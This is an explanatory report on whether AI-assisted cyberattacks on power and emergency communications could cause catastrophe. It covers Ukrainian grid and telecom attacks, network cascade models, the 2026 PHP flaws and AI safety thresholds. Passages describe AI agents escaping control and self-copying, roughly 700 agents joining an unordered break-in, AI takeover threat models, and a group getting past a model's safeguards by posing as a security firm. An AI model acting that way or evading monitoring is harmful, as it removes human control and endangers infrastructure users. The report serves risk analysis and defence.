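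The study also covers only treatment inside hospitals, so it doesn't measure what happens when a 911 call fails. Some kinds of delay may do little harm. McGlave and colleagues cite research on heart patients admitted during national cardiology meetings, when many senior doctors were away. These patients received less intensive treatment but were no more likely to die.

### Counting deaths after Hurricane Maria

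Hurricane Maria shows that many people can die after a storm has passed, and that officials can easily miss these deaths. The first official count was 64. A study commissioned by Puerto Rico's government later estimated 2,975 deaths, and a review of all the estimates put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*.

The higher figures are estimates of excess deaths, the number of people who died minus the number who would normally have died in the same months. This count includes a diabetic whose insulin spoiled and a heart patient who couldn't call for help, even if no doctor mentioned the hurricane on the death certificate. The result depends on how researchers estimate the normal number, which was difficult in Puerto Rico because so many people left the island.

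But the method counts deaths without showing what caused them. A month after the storm, only nine of 68 hospitals had their power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. Dialysis centres, which patients with failed kidneys need several times a week, seem to have lacked generator fuel, clean water and working phones at the same time. Any one of several things might have saved a patient who died after missing treatment, so it makes little sense to attribute a fixed share of the deaths to the loss of communications.

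Puerto Rico hadn't adopted the US procedure for certifying disaster deaths before Hurricane Maria, so the first count of 64 deaths probably also missed some people whom the storm killed directly. The gap between that count and the later estimate of about 3,000 is therefore not a measure of failed response. Maria is strong evidence that thousands of deaths can accompany a months-long loss of essential services, but it offers little evidence of how many lives working telephones would have saved.

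### Neighbours and second phones

People in trouble do more than wait for an ambulance. After a building collapses or a river floods, the first rescuers are often relatives and neighbours, who don't need a dispatcher to find the house. In the Australian cases, a grandmother reached for a second phone, and a man who found his partner unresponsive rang a neighbour with medical experience. Goto and colleagues also found that help from bystanders changed the relationship between ambulance delay and survival, so the same delay doesn't harm every patient equally.

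This help has limits, since a neighbour who can pull someone out of a flooded car can't operate on internal bleeding. Many bystanders also know how to give CPR only because a call taker explains it, so if the call fails, they lose that advice as well as the ambulance.

Automatic rerouting has limits too. Australian phones are supposed to "camp on" to another company's network when their own fails. Telstra said this worked as intended during its outage, but in the Optus outage only 66 callers used it successfully. Kerry Schott, who reviewed the failure for Optus, found that the switch might take 40 to 60 seconds for many calls, and that people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long in silence. Schott found it "puzzling" that the switch hadn't worked for most callers, and noted that some phones of the same model connected while others didn't. Optus has agreed to tell its customers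 about the wait, which would give them a reason to stay on the line.

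## Could a combined attack turn a crisis into a catastrophe?

A combined attack on infrastructure and communications could make a local disaster much worse. It could plausibly cause a national catastrophe, though no cyberattack has come close to causing one. The case for a global catastrophe is much weaker, because nobody has shown how broken infrastructure alone could kill a tenth of humanity. An attack would probably have to trigger or coincide with something else, such as a war, to kill that many people.

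### When power and communications fail together

The 2012 derecho, a windstorm, cut off electricity and emergency calls in the same night. Three cyberattacks on Ukraine are the closest deliberate equivalents.

On 23 December 2015 attackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, hitting all three within half an hour and cutting off about 225,000 customers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the attackers also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls. Robert M. Lee, who co-wrote the study, explained in eWeek's *Attacks on Ukrainian Power Providers Hold Lessons for the Future* that a grid operator learns of a blackout either from its control system or from customers who ring up. The attackers had taken over the control systems, and at one company they blocked the phones as well.

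Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. The attack hit local distribution networks, so the rest of the grid kept running, and SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the country's power system as low. But the attackers had permanently disabled some substation equipment, and two months later the companies were still operating under constraints. It is unclear how much the blocked calls slowed the repair. Those calls were to a utility, so people could presumably still reach an ambulance.

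On 24 February 2022, as Russia's invasion began, attackers disabled most of the modems in Ukraine that were using Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Ukrainian official who spoke of a "huge loss in communications". The attack also affected tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe. The encyclopaedia entry *Viasat hack* adds that it disrupted the remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a small example of a communications failure affecting the power system of a country that wasn't at war.

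Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) gives a milder account. According to the company, the attack affected only several thousand customers in Ukraine, all on one part of the network used mainly by households, and spared the satellite and the government users Viasat served directly. The company fully stabilised the network within several days, although it had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Viasat has a reason to stress what survived, but both accounts could be right if a few of the lost connections were especially important.

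The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest phone company, came closest to the danger described in the previous section. Kyivstar had 24.3 million mobile subscribers, more than half the population, according to AAP's *Largest cyberattack of war hits Ukraine phone operator*. On 12 December 2023, hackers destroyed part of its computer systems. The effects lasted at least 48 hours, according to British intelligence quoted in Ukrinform's *UK intel*. The attack caused problems with air-raid alerts in parts of Kyiv Oblast, Sumy and Dnipro, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Hack on phone operator causes issues with air raid alert*.

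Ukraine had other ways to warn people. Ukrinform's *Air raid alert system disabled after cyberattack on Kyivstar telecom operator* describes loudspeaker announcements in the Kyiv region, where residents could also use Wi-Fi at public "Invincibility Points". Online.UA's *Failure in Kyivstar* reports that the outage would not affect the alert system in the city of Kyiv. Most of Kyivstar's services were back on 14 December, according to The Record's *Ukraine telecom cyberattack one of ‘highest-impact’ hacks of the war*. Nobody seems to have established whether anyone was hurt because an alert failed.

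Ukraine may be an unusually hard target for this kind of attack, because by 2023 it had spent almost two years coping with a full-scale war. A country at peace might have newer, more automated systems but fewer people who have practised working without them.

### How one failure causes another

Power and communications depend on each other. Control systems at power stations and substations receive commands over a communications network, while mobile masts and internet routers need electricity, as *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) explains. A failure in one system can therefore spread to the other and then back, causing more damage. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this as a feedback process that continues until the two systems reach a steady state.

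The best-known theory of this process comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (published in *Nature* in 2010). They imagined two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them, with random links inside each. Every node (a power station or a computer) depends on one partner in the other network, and stops working if that partner fails or if it loses contact with the main connected part of its own network.

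The question is how many nodes have to survive an initial random failure for a large connected part to remain. If each node has k links on average, the answers are:

Single network: share that must survive = 1 / k

Two interdependent networks: share that must survive = 2.4554 / k

If nodes have four links on average, a single network holds together as long as more than 25 per cent of its nodes survive, while two interdependent networks need about 61 per cent to survive.

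Suppose a failure knocks out 40 per cent of the power stations and their partner computers, leaving 60 per cent of each. Some of the surviving power stations have lost contact with the main group, so the share still working falls to 53 per cent. In a single network, the failures would stop there. But the computers that relied on the disconnected stations now fail too and cut off other computers, leaving 43 per cent of the computers working. More power stations then fail, leaving 39 per cent, then 36, and so on until neither network has a large working part.

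The paired networks also collapse abruptly. As a single network loses nodes, its connected part shrinks gradually to nothing. In the paired networks, about 31 per cent of the nodes still work together just above the threshold, and almost none do just below it. An operator watching such a system might see a serious but stable problem until one more failure brought down the rest.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few very well-connected hubs make interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off. In a single network, such hubs make random failures less damaging than they would be if links were spread evenly.

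### Why real grids behave differently

The model leaves out operators' efforts to stop a cascade. It also assumes that anything cut off from the main network stops working, although a hospital with a generator can keep running for a while. The 61 per cent threshold therefore applies to random networks and doesn't show how much of a real grid has to survive.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested how much these omissions matter. Using data on the Polish power grid, they simulated the failure of a random 5 per cent of its 2,383 nodes and varied the share of the grid linked to a communications network. In a model like Buldyrev's, every additional link made the damage worse.

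They then built three models in which electricity followed the laws of physics and operators could use the communications network to spot overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. In two of them, more links meant less damage, even though one of the two allowed communications equipment to lose power along with the area around it. Links did harm only in the third model, where generators and customers went offline the moment their communications node failed, a design that engineers try hard to avoid.

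Some of the physics is worrying. When a power line fails, its electricity moves to other lines and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. Korkali and colleagues found that the Polish grid on its own was much more fragile under realistic power flows than a simple model of spreading failures suggested. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) had already concluded, in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, that measures based only on a grid's connections can be misleading.

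The effect of a link between networks may also depend on how many other links they have. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds that a few links help, because a neighbouring network can absorb excess load. With too many, neighbours pass on more load than they absorb, and large cascades become more frequent.

None of these models includes an attacker inside the control system. In Korkali's model, failures are random and the communications network always carries genuine measurements and commands. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers caused the blackout by using the power companies' own controls. An intruder with an operator's access can harm the grid through the same connections the operator would use to save it. So links between systems probably make accidents less dangerous, but their effect in an attack depends on who controls them.

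### An attacker that nobody can switch off

The Ukrainian cases ended because people could repair the damage faster than the attackers added to it. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe how that might change. They expect governments to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. These agents would be designed to attack power, water and fuel supplies, because threatening civilians is a cheap way to coerce an enemy. A small country might set one to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government.

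Governments afraid of falling behind could deploy such agents before testing them properly. An agent that escaped control could copy itself across many networks, or split into parts that ran on different machines. Defenders who removed it from one place could never be sure they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar argue that this makes it more dangerous than a runaway military robot, which eventually needs fuel and ammunition.

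In 2025, the last stage of an attack, in which the AI agent decides what to do with its access and does it, was acknowledged to be the weakest link. That objection has lost much of its force now that AI models have completed a simulated attack on an industrial system and, in July 2026, about 700 agents joined a break-in that nobody had ordered.

The weakest step now seems to be the one from an AI agent surviving on a network to causing mass harm. Dubber and Lazar point out that the WannaCry and NotPetya malware did more than $14 billion in damage without any ability to adapt, but most of that damage was to ordinary computers. To the objection that such agents would be fragile, they reply that network traffic comes in standard, labelled formats, so an agent can read it more easily than a robot can read a battlefield. That is a good answer for networks, but being able to read traffic doesn't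 mean an agent knows what will happen when it closes a particular valve.

Spreading a large AI model over many machines also has drawbacks. Dubber and Lazar accept that slow and unreliable connections would limit how fast and how secretly the agent could act. The agent would also need electricity and communications, so the more successful its attacks, the fewer copies would still be running. Copies in other countries might survive, which is some reason not to rely on this limit. The argument makes a persistent series of disruptions believable, but it does much less to explain why they would kill on a catastrophic scale.

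### Many harms at once

The damage could also come from several problems that make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, sets this out in three claims:

1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and easier access to weapons.
2. Together these will do much more harm than they would separately.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe.

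The second claim applies the idea of a catastrophe multiplier to a whole society. Bales thinks some harms would reduce society's ability to deal with the others. Frequent attacks on infrastructure, for example, could use up money, staff and attention. COVID-19 similarly left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else at its peak. Repeated disasters can also wear people out, so they respond less well to the next one.

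The third claim is the weak one, and Bales calls any argument for it speculative. "Catastrophe" here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example by extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Bales's evidence about attacks on infrastructure is on a much smaller scale. The WannaCry attack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The paper's main routes to catastrophe are extreme concentration of power, gradual loss of control to AI systems, and a takeover by AI, none of which requires a blackout. Bales does suggest in a footnote that a weakened society might be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war.

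Bales also sets aside the ways AI could improve defence, because the aim is to explore how things might go badly wrong. That's a sensible way to build a scenario, but it means the paper can't show how likely the scenario is.

A study for the US government also found little empirical evidence on AI risk, and little rigorous modelling. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compared AI with asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They concluded that AI amplifies other catastrophic risks and could destabilise critical infrastructure. They estimated that a medium-sized asteroid, which could devastate a country, hits about once every 100,000 years, but they called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

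Willis and colleagues therefore show that the risk deserves attention, but they offer little support for the claim that it is high, because their argument lacks a mechanism that leads from unstable infrastructure to deaths around the world. Evidence on AI's cyber abilities has grown a lot since 2024, but evidence about that mechanism has not.

### Coordinated attacks and a slide into war

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) comes closest to describing a combined attack. In its worst case, attackers use AI to find the most important points in power grids, financial networks, transport and health care. They strike in the order that does the most damage and change tactics as defenders respond. Failures in the energy supply then spread to communications, the economy and the armed forces.

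The report presents this scenario as a stress test and doesn't estimate its probability. It draws on workshops with more than 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the work. The scenario is weakest where it goes from AI speeding up parts of an attack to one group succeeding against several sectors at once. It also includes little detail on how quickly each service might return. In the attacks on Ukraine, the main disruption lasted hours or days.

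However, the Federation of American Scientists describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require a long blackout. During a sudden attack, a government may not know who is responsible, what they want or how far they have got, and it might use military force to regain control or deter more attacks. The Federation also warns that a country could mistake a strike on its command systems for an attempt to disable its nuclear weapons. If that led to war, nearly all of the deaths would come from the war rather than from the cyberattack that started it.

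This may be the most plausible way for an attack on infrastructure to contribute to a global catastrophe, but it requires governments to escalate, and so far they have been restrained. The United States responded even to NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges. Governments might be less restrained if an attack killed thousands of people or happened when two nuclear powers were already close to war.

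### Can attackers get the timing right?

A group with enough skill and patience can hit several targets at once. The attackers in Ukraine struck three companies within 30 minutes, but they may have spent six months or more inside the networks first. Such coordination takes time, as the subversive trilemma predicts.

Timing an attack to coincide with a natural disaster is harder. Suppose a region has three severe storms a year. A one-day outage on a random date would have less than a 1 per cent chance of overlapping with one. Attackers could instead keep their access secret and wait for a storm. But if defenders had a 10 per cent chance of finding them each month, the attackers would have only a 28 per cent chance of going undetected for a year.

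But a six-week outage like the one in Suisun City would have about a 30 per cent chance of overlapping with at least one of those storms, even if the attacker didn't time it. A state that starts a war chooses the date, so it can time a cyberattack to match, as the Viasat attack showed. AI could also make it easier to wait for a crisis, if agents kept hidden access to many networks at once and defenders found only some of it.

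### How much do repairs help?

Engineers start restoring service as soon as it fails, so the number of people affected at the start is a poor guide to the total harm. If an attack cut off 10 million customers and crews reconnected half of those still without power each day, the number would fall to 5 million, then 2.5 million and so on, for a total of about 20 million customer-days without power.

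Now suppose that the phones are down as well, and crews who can't easily talk to each other reconnect only a quarter of the remaining customers each day. The total doubles to 40 million customer-days, although the attack on the power supply was no larger. A combined attack could do most of its additional damage by slowing repairs, and scenarios that only add up the initial failures would leave this out.

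The repairs could take much longer if attackers still had access and undid the work, or if they had broken large equipment that might take months to replace. The 2015 attackers damaged some devices, but nobody has yet combined lasting damage with an outage across a large part of a country.

### Long chains and linked failures

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, because readers may find every step believable and forget to multiply the probabilities. None of the four arguments above gives probabilities for its steps, so none can show that the result is likely.

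Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by treating linked failures as independent. Suppose a city has a 1 per cent chance each year of a major power failure and a 1 per cent chance of losing phone service. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in about one year in 10,000. But if phone service fails in half of all major power failures, the chance of both is one in 200, or 50 times as high.

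The correct method is to ask how likely each failure is once the earlier ones have happened:

Chance of all three = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Here A might be a power failure, B the loss of the phones and C the failure of the backup call centre. An attack makes the later probabilities even higher, because one person may be causing all three. Hardly any data exist for these probabilities. Storms provide some, but they don't show what happens when someone deliberately targets the backup.

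### Local, national and global scales

People who disagree about whether a cyberattack could be "catastrophic" are often thinking of events of very different sizes.

| Scale | What it means here | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local disaster | A city or region can't cope alone, but others can help | Real outages during storms; deaths in hospitals hit by ransomware |
| National catastrophe | Services fail so widely, or for so long, that help from elsewhere in the country is not enough | Hurricane Maria and the Kyivstar attack, each a partial match |
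| Global catastrophe | At least a tenth of humanity dies | Expert opinion and scenarios |

There is fairly good evidence that a combined attack could worsen a local disaster. Storms and attackers have both disabled emergency lines, and delays kill people who need urgent help. However, there is no confirmed case in which a deliberate attack on emergency communications made a disaster deadlier.

No attack has caused a national catastrophe, but there are two partial precedents. About 3,000 people died after Hurricane Maria left Puerto Rico without essential services for months. The cyberattack on Kyivstar disrupted communications for half of Ukraine, but most services returned in two days. To cause a national catastrophe, an attack would need something like Kyivstar's reach and Maria's duration. Attackers would probably have to physically damage many different sites or keep breaking in faster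 than defenders could remove them. AI could help with both, so it is reasonable to plan for a national catastrophe.

A global catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more than 800 million people, over 250,000 times the death toll of Hurricane Maria. Stauffer and colleagues admit that the 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and some researchers prefer 25 per cent. They list infrastructure disruption among the hazards that might escalate worldwide, but a hazard needed only five survey responses to be considered. They also had in mind causes other than attacks, such as solar flares and ordinary breakdowns. They cite an estimate that up to five billion people could starve after a nuclear war, but give no comparable figure for infrastructure disruption.

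To reach that scale directly, an attack would have to cause long failures on several continents, whose power grids and water systems are mostly separate. Shared software could give them a common weakness, as it did for the victims of NotPetya, but those organisations recovered by rebuilding their computers. More plausibly, an attack could worsen another global catastrophe. If a pandemic were already killing a tenth of humanity, an attack on hospitals and communications that raised the death toll by 1 per cent would kill another eight million people.

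## Can AI help defenders as much as it helps attackers?

AI helps defenders find software flaws and shows them which are dangerous. It does much less to speed up installing fixes, which is the slowest step in a power station or a waterworks. Website operators may therefore keep up with attackers while plant operators fall behind. AI developers can keep their best models away from most attackers for a while, but open-weight models have been catching up within months.

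### The race to fix a flaw

Removing a flaw takes three steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw and works out how dangerous it is.
2. The software's developers write a fix, test it and release it.
3. Everyone who uses the software installs the fix.

Attackers can strike an owner at any time before that owner finishes the third step, as long as they know how to exploit the flaw:

Days exposed = day the owner installs the fix − day attackers have a working attack

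Suppose defenders find a flaw on day 0 and need 60 days to write a fix, and attackers have a working attack by day 50. A website that installs the fix 10 days after its release is exposed for 20 days, but a plant that waits 300 days for planned maintenance is exposed for 310.

Now suppose AI cuts the time to write the fix to 20 days and lets attackers strike on day 25. Both owners are exposed for 15 fewer days. The website's exposure falls by three-quarters, from 20 days to 5, but the plant's falls only from 310 days to 295.

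### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Nearly 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that had existed for decades and could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw |
| 11 August 2026 | Researchers report a working attack |
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
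| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the two-year delay. In 2024 nobody knew a practical way to exploit the problem. The security team drew up several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking other software. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and also blames a lack of staff.

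AI helped end the delay by showing that the danger was real. The security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack 12 days later. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz did so on 24 August. Wiz's researchers, quoted in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026), thought such an attack was close to the limit of what people could work out without AI.

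The fix then became the Foundation's top security priority, but still took 71 days, with several people working on it full time. The flaws were in parts of PHP that almost every request to a website uses, so a careless fix could have broken a great many sites. AI had made finding the flaws much faster, but seems to have helped less with fixing them.

On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. PHP released the fixes the next day. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts to exploit the flaws as early as 17 October, so someone may have known about them before the leak. OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). The public evidence supports this and puts AI ahead by about two months. But this head start did not help ordinary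 website owners in the four days between the first reported attempts and the release, because they had no fix to install.

The feared mass break-ins had not happened by late October. Arghire reports "mass activity" soon after the release, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found few signs of successful large-scale attacks. Both can be true, since attackers may try thousands of servers and get into very few. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the alarm was an overreaction. We can't tell from the lack of mass break-ins, because a quick response would also have prevented them.

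Fixing the two flaws didn't end the race either. Another flaw became public two days after the October release and wasn't fixed until November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). One of the seven critical flaws patched in the November release came from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### Why a waterworks would fare worse

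The owner of a website could switch it off. *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider disconnecting their internet-facing applications. Several European governments took sites offline as a precaution, according to Stanciuc's *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (2026). A town can manage without its council's website for an afternoon, but shutting down its water system until the next planned maintenance could leave it without water for months.

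Websites also had temporary protection. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many sites, began filtering out attacks about 11 hours before the fix was scheduled for release, so one company could protect a huge number of site owners who had done nothing themselves. Few industrial controllers have a service like this in front of them.

The PHP fix also came from one project, and suppliers such as Ubuntu distributed it the same day. A waterworks may have controllers from several manufacturers, each with its own updates, and some may have stopped issuing any. Web servers have a milder form of this problem. Every PHP version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws, but the project released fixes for only four recent version lines, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions.

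Defense also depends on how much attention a flaw gets. OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others spent weeks preparing for the release because so many sites were at risk. A flaw in a pump controller used by 200 towns probably wouldn't get the same preparation, though it might be more dangerous to the people who live there.

A plant's controllers don't need to be on the public internet, which is one advantage for defenders. An operator who closes an unnecessary connection protects the equipment from many remote attackers without waiting for a fix.

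### A test on a real network

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in which AISI staff had several AI models look for weaknesses in a separate copy of AISI's cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real users or data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

They found several serious problems, which AISI then fixed. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work by combining five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in model use, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

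Of the methods AISI tried, asking a model to read the platform's source code was the easiest to set up but took the most staff time. It produced the largest number of alarming reports, but many described problems that were minor or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers who knew the system could tell which ones mattered. Letting an agent try the attacks, or having a security researcher guide it, gave more reliable results.

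PHP's security team had the same problem on a larger scale. Between 1 July and mid-October it published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix.

AISI's test is good evidence that AI can help a skilled organisation fix its own network. It is weaker evidence that AI can help a small waterworks, which may have nobody to sort the reports and can't give an agent a safe copy of the plant to attack. The result also suggests that AI can help attackers, because an intruder with a researcher's access might have found the same five-step route for the same £150. AISI's basic alerting system detected none of the agents' activity, although a more advanced one flagged some of it.

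### Early access for defenders

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by letting them use the most capable models first. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. They included the 12 members of Project Glasswing, a partnership for sharing security information. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions, and the company has helped federal agencies, state and local governments and US allies sign up.

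The forty organisations with access are few compared with the thousands of emergency call centres in the United States alone. But a company that makes widely used software can release a fix to all its customers at once, so more organisations could benefit than have access, provided they install the fix.

The head start was also shorter than expected. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched that ability in AISI's tests within about a month, although OpenAI also restricted access to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

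The clearest public result comes from OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which helps maintainers of open-source software and included Calif's work on PHP. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination among PHP's developers, security companies and researchers. The PHP Foundation had also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it doesn't credit that scan with finding the October flaws, which suggests that different models and methods can miss different things.

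Giving more defenders early warning also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the warning, telling 10 would create about a 10 per cent chance of a leak, and telling 50 would create an almost 40 per cent chance. After the PHP leak, OpenAI published a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. The plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

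### Who gains in the long run?

Optimists point out that software has a limited number of flaws, and that fixing a flaw removes it for all attackers. Defenders can also examine code before they release it. Meserole told the congressional subcommittee that AI could help developers avoid flaws as they write software, test fixes, and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

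Pessimists answer that an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Michael Leland of the software company Island told Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, that defenders have always relied on the delay between a flaw existing and someone being able to exploit it, and AI is shortening that delay.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offered a way to reconcile these views in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both put more resources into finding flaws. The extra effort helped attackers at first, but helped defenders once both sides searched thoroughly enough.

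A simplified version shows why, and also what happens when owners don't install fixes. Let N be the number of flaws, p the chance that each side finds any particular one, and f the share of fixes that owners have installed:

Flaws attackers can use = N × p × (1 − f × p)

With 100 flaws, the results are roughly:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | All fixes installed | 90% installed | 30% installed |
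|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 43 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 70 |

If owners install every fix, better searching for software flaws puts them at greater risk for a while but then makes them safer, because defenders have by then found nearly every flaw that attackers find. Attackers keep gaining as searching improves if owners install half of the fixes or fewer. The same AI could therefore make websites safer in the long run and old industrial equipment more dangerous.

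The model assumes that the two sides search independently. If both used similar AI systems, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help whichever side searched first. The model also treats every flaw as equally useful, although an attacker might need several to reach a pump.

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson found in their models that automatically writing attacks helped attackers more than automatically writing fixes helped defenders, but that installing fixes faster could matter more than either. For infrastructure, this suggests that spending on replacing or updating old equipment may do more good than spending on finding more flaws in it.

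### When is a model too dangerous to release normally?

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need more safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum has collected its six members' cyber thresholds, though companies revise them. The table gives the "high" thresholds for Microsoft and OpenAI, which also have a higher "critical" level.

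| Company | Ability that calls for more safeguards |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| Meta | Taking over a well-protected company network unaided, or exploiting critical new flaws before defenders can fix them (Meta also has a threshold for fraud) |
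| Microsoft | Helping people with low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting important flaws |

Most of these thresholds cover models that help unskilled people or carry out an attack without human direction. The Forum acknowledges that they generally don't cover highly skilled attackers, such as states, who could do the most harm. It also leaves open how to treat a model that gives a little help to a very large number of novices.

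Words such as "significantly" leave much to each company's judgement. Amazon's threshold also compares a model's help with what other publicly available research and tools provide, so it gets harder to cross as free models improve.

### Refusals, monitoring and open-weight models

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for misuse and limit who can use it. Refusals are hard to get right because a defender checking a program for flaws may make the same request as an attacker, and a strict model would refuse both. Vetting users, as Trusted Access does, bases the decision on who is asking rather than what they ask, but it depends on spotting false identities. The group that used Claude for spying in 2025 got past its safeguards by posing as a security firm.

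Monitoring can catch a suspicious pattern across requests that each look harmless. But attackers can divide the work among models from different companies, as the attacker in Monterrey did, so each company sees only part of it. The Forum's members have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, which could help, but the agreement covers only six companies.

None of these controls works on an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. AISI estimates that such models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so withholding a closed model gives defenders only that much time. The delay helps those who can patch within days, but a plant that installs fixes once a year may still be waiting when attackers get a free model of similar ability.

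A waterworks that changes a default password is harder to break into, whatever AI model the attacker has. Meserole therefore went too far in telling Congress that efforts to secure US infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also stopped rivals from distilling its best models.

### Government control over releases

The US government has also influenced who gets the most capable models. In spring 2026 the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos because of national security concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios.

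Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

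Controls like these can give defenders time, but they can also take away a tool defenders need. Calif used a version of GPT-5.6 to find its PHP attack in August. A long ban on that model might have delayed the discovery, unless the government had made an exception for security researchers.

### What counts as catastrophic harm in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

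This definition leaves out much of the danger to infrastructure. If a person directs an attack and AI only supplies knowledge the person lacks, the attack doesn't fit the law's description of a cyberattack by a model. Separate attacks on 50 small towns might not meet the definition either if a court treated each as its own incident. An attack on an emergency line during a storm could contribute to more than 50 deaths, but investigators have struggled to link even a few deaths to failed calls.

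The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, set a higher casualty threshold, defining "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the original figures are an unreliable guide to the final law.

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines systemic risk by a model's large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety and security, without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's code of practice for these models (2025) lists large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure, as a systemic risk. The code covers both the risk that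 models make attacks easier for more people and the risk that they make the effects worse.

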